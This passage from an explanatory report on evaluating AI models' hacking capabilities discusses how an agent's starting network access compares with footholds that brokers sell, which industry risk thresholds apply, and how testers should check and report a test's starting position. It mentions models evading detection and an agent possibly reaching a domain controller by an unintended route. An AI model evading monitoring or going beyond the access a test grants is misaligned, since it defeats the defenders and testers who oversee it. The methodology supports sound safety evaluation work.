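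This reply matters because AI companies are particularly worried about novices. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, identifies two common thresholds for extra safeguards. One is whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is whether it can carry out a whole attack without human help. The companies' thresholds mostly don't address highly skilled groups, which are the most likely to have good contacts among brokers.

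Still, outsiders can buy access. Purbeck allegedly bought a server login from a criminal marketplace, and Albashiti sold access to 50 networks to a stranger who turned out to be an FBI agent. Novices may also be able to do without a broker. Sperisen and colleagues think it's reasonable to assume that unskilled people will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems with AI, if they can't already.

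How much the omission matters also depends on which stages of an attack take the most time, effort or knowledge. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is that it could make these demanding stages easy. To identify them, the researchers used Mandiant's records of real breaches and asked experts to estimate how demanding the stages are relative to one another, though they acknowledge that such estimates are subjective. They name research into software flaws, exploit development and sophisticated social engineering as barriers that have traditionally limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

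Attackers often use all three to get in, so a test that starts inside may leave out the stages where AI could make the most difference. Brokers can still sell access for $1,000, probably because they don't need to break into any particular company. They can sell access to whichever companies are easy to break into, while an attacker who wants a specific, well-defended company may find no listing for it and have to do all the work of breaking in.

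Skipping the break-in is therefore reasonable when the test represents an experienced criminal who will attack any company whose network access is for sale. It is much less reasonable when the test represents a novice without contacts, or an attack on one particular company.

Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how far a model reduces the cost of each stage compared with a person or existing tools. For the break-in, another baseline is the market price of access. In the example above, a working login costs c/v, or about $1,400. A model that needs $3,000 of computing to break into a similar company hasn't made entry cheaper for attackers who can buy access, though it may have made entry possible for others.

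They also found that evaluations often overlook evasion and persistence. In their tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security, which includes evading detection, but in only about 6% of attempts to exploit vulnerabilities. Current models are far more capable, so these numbers are out of date. But a buyer still has to stay hidden after paying for access, and a test that starts the agent inside the network can measure this only if the network has working monitoring.

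### Matching the start to the claim

Success from a weak starting position is stronger evidence of ability than success from a strong one, while failure is stronger evidence of inability when the position is strong. A model that fails with a domain administrator's account and a network map would very probably fail with less, but a model that fails from outside may only have been unable to break in. A tester who wants to show that a model is safe should therefore give it a strong position, and one who wants to show that it is dangerous should give it a weak one.

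| Claim | Suitable start | Main risk of misreading |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ability has a certain upper limit | The strongest plausible foothold, with good tools and information | Treating a success as typical of real attackers |
| A buyer could do this with the model | Several footholds that brokers commonly sell, on monitored machines | Assuming that every attacker can buy them |
| The model can attack a company unaided | Public addresses and a goal, with no account | Treating a failure to break in as an inability to do the rest |

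Even when an agent fails from a generous starting position, the failure doesn't prove an upper limit on what it can do, because it might succeed with better software or a larger budget. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers equip their agents differently, which makes results hard to compare between companies.

Companies' thresholds often imply a starting position without stating it. The Forum reports that one of Meta's thresholds is automated "end-to-end compromise" of a corporate-scale environment that follows best practices such as multi-factor login. An agent that starts with a working connection to the internal network may never have to get past that login. A test of this threshold should therefore start the agent outside the network, or at least give it only a password that doesn't work without the second factor.

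One of OpenAI's two criteria for the Critical rating also involves an "end-to-end" attack without specifying where the attack starts. The most natural reading would be that it starts outside the target's network, and a success from there would count even if the criterion allows starting inside.

For the threshold about novices, the evaluation should start with whatever access a novice could get without the model's help. The Forum describes controlled trials that compare people with AI assistance to people with only existing tools. If the organisers give both groups a purchased login, the trial measures how much the model helps after entry. If they give neither group one, it also measures whether the model helps people get in. The Forum advises companies to state what an attack requires, including tools, skills and resources, and these requirements should include access.

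### A reporting checklist

Whatever start a tester chooses, readers need enough detail to compare it with what brokers sell:

1. Fill in all seven items of the access profile, and write "none" where the agent gets nothing.
2. Check the start before the first run, and restore a clean copy of the network before every run.
3. State the claim that the start is meant to support.
4. Report the number of runs, successes, time and tokens separately for each start.
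5. If an average is useful, weight the starts by their share of the market, and name the source of the weights.

Checking the starting position means trying things that should fail as well as things that should work. An ordinary scan from the attack machine would probably have missed Zero Energy's router error because it would have used the machine's real address, so the check has to include traffic with a false sender address. The table shows invented log entries for a network that the agent should start outside, and for two other checks that apply when the tester supplies an account or installs EDR.

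| Check | Log entry if the start is correct | Log entry if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Send traffic from outside to the domain controller, with an inside address as the sender | `ROUTER outside src=10.20.0.99 dst=10.20.1.5 DENY` | `ROUTER outside src=10.20.0.99 dst=10.20.1.5 ALLOW` |
| Sign in with the supplied account and list its groups | `USER jlee groups=Domain Users` | `USER jlee groups=Domain Users, Domain Admins` |
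| Open a harmless file that EDR should block | `EDR test-file BLOCKED` | No entry |
| Compare the network with the clean copy | `SNAPSHOT differences=0` | `SNAPSHOT differences=1 new-account=temp01` |

In the faulty router entry, an inside address appears on the outside connection and the router lets it through. A missing entry can matter just as much. If opening the test file produces no EDR log entry, EDR may be switched off, and the agent would face weaker defences than the profile states. An unexpected account could be left over from an earlier run.

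Testers can also check the order of events during a run. An agent that starts outside the network should take over a public-facing machine, or obtain a login, before it reaches a domain controller. If the domain controller's log shows contact from the agent before either of these happens, the tester should stop and find out how the agent got there. It may have found a route the designers missed, or the network may be giving it access they didn't intend.

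Weighting the results by starting position requires more judgement. If a model succeeds in 30% of runs as a domain user, 40% as a local administrator and 95% as a domain administrator, its average success rate depends on which broker listings supply the weights.

| Weights | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Rapid7's three main privilege labels | 55% |
| Cyberint's 2024 counts, by its chart | 57% |
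| Cyberint's 2024 counts, by its text | 52% |
| Rapid7's labels, with 194 unlabelled threads counted as domain user | 45% |

Treating the threads with no privilege label as ordinary accounts lowers the average by ten percentage points. The disagreement between Rapid7 and Cyberint makes little difference here.

In this example, an attacker succeeds 30% of the time with a domain user's login and 95% of the time with a domain administrator's account, so none of these averages describes any particular attacker. With separate figures for each kind of access, a reader can recalculate the average when the market changes, or look up the kind that concerns them.
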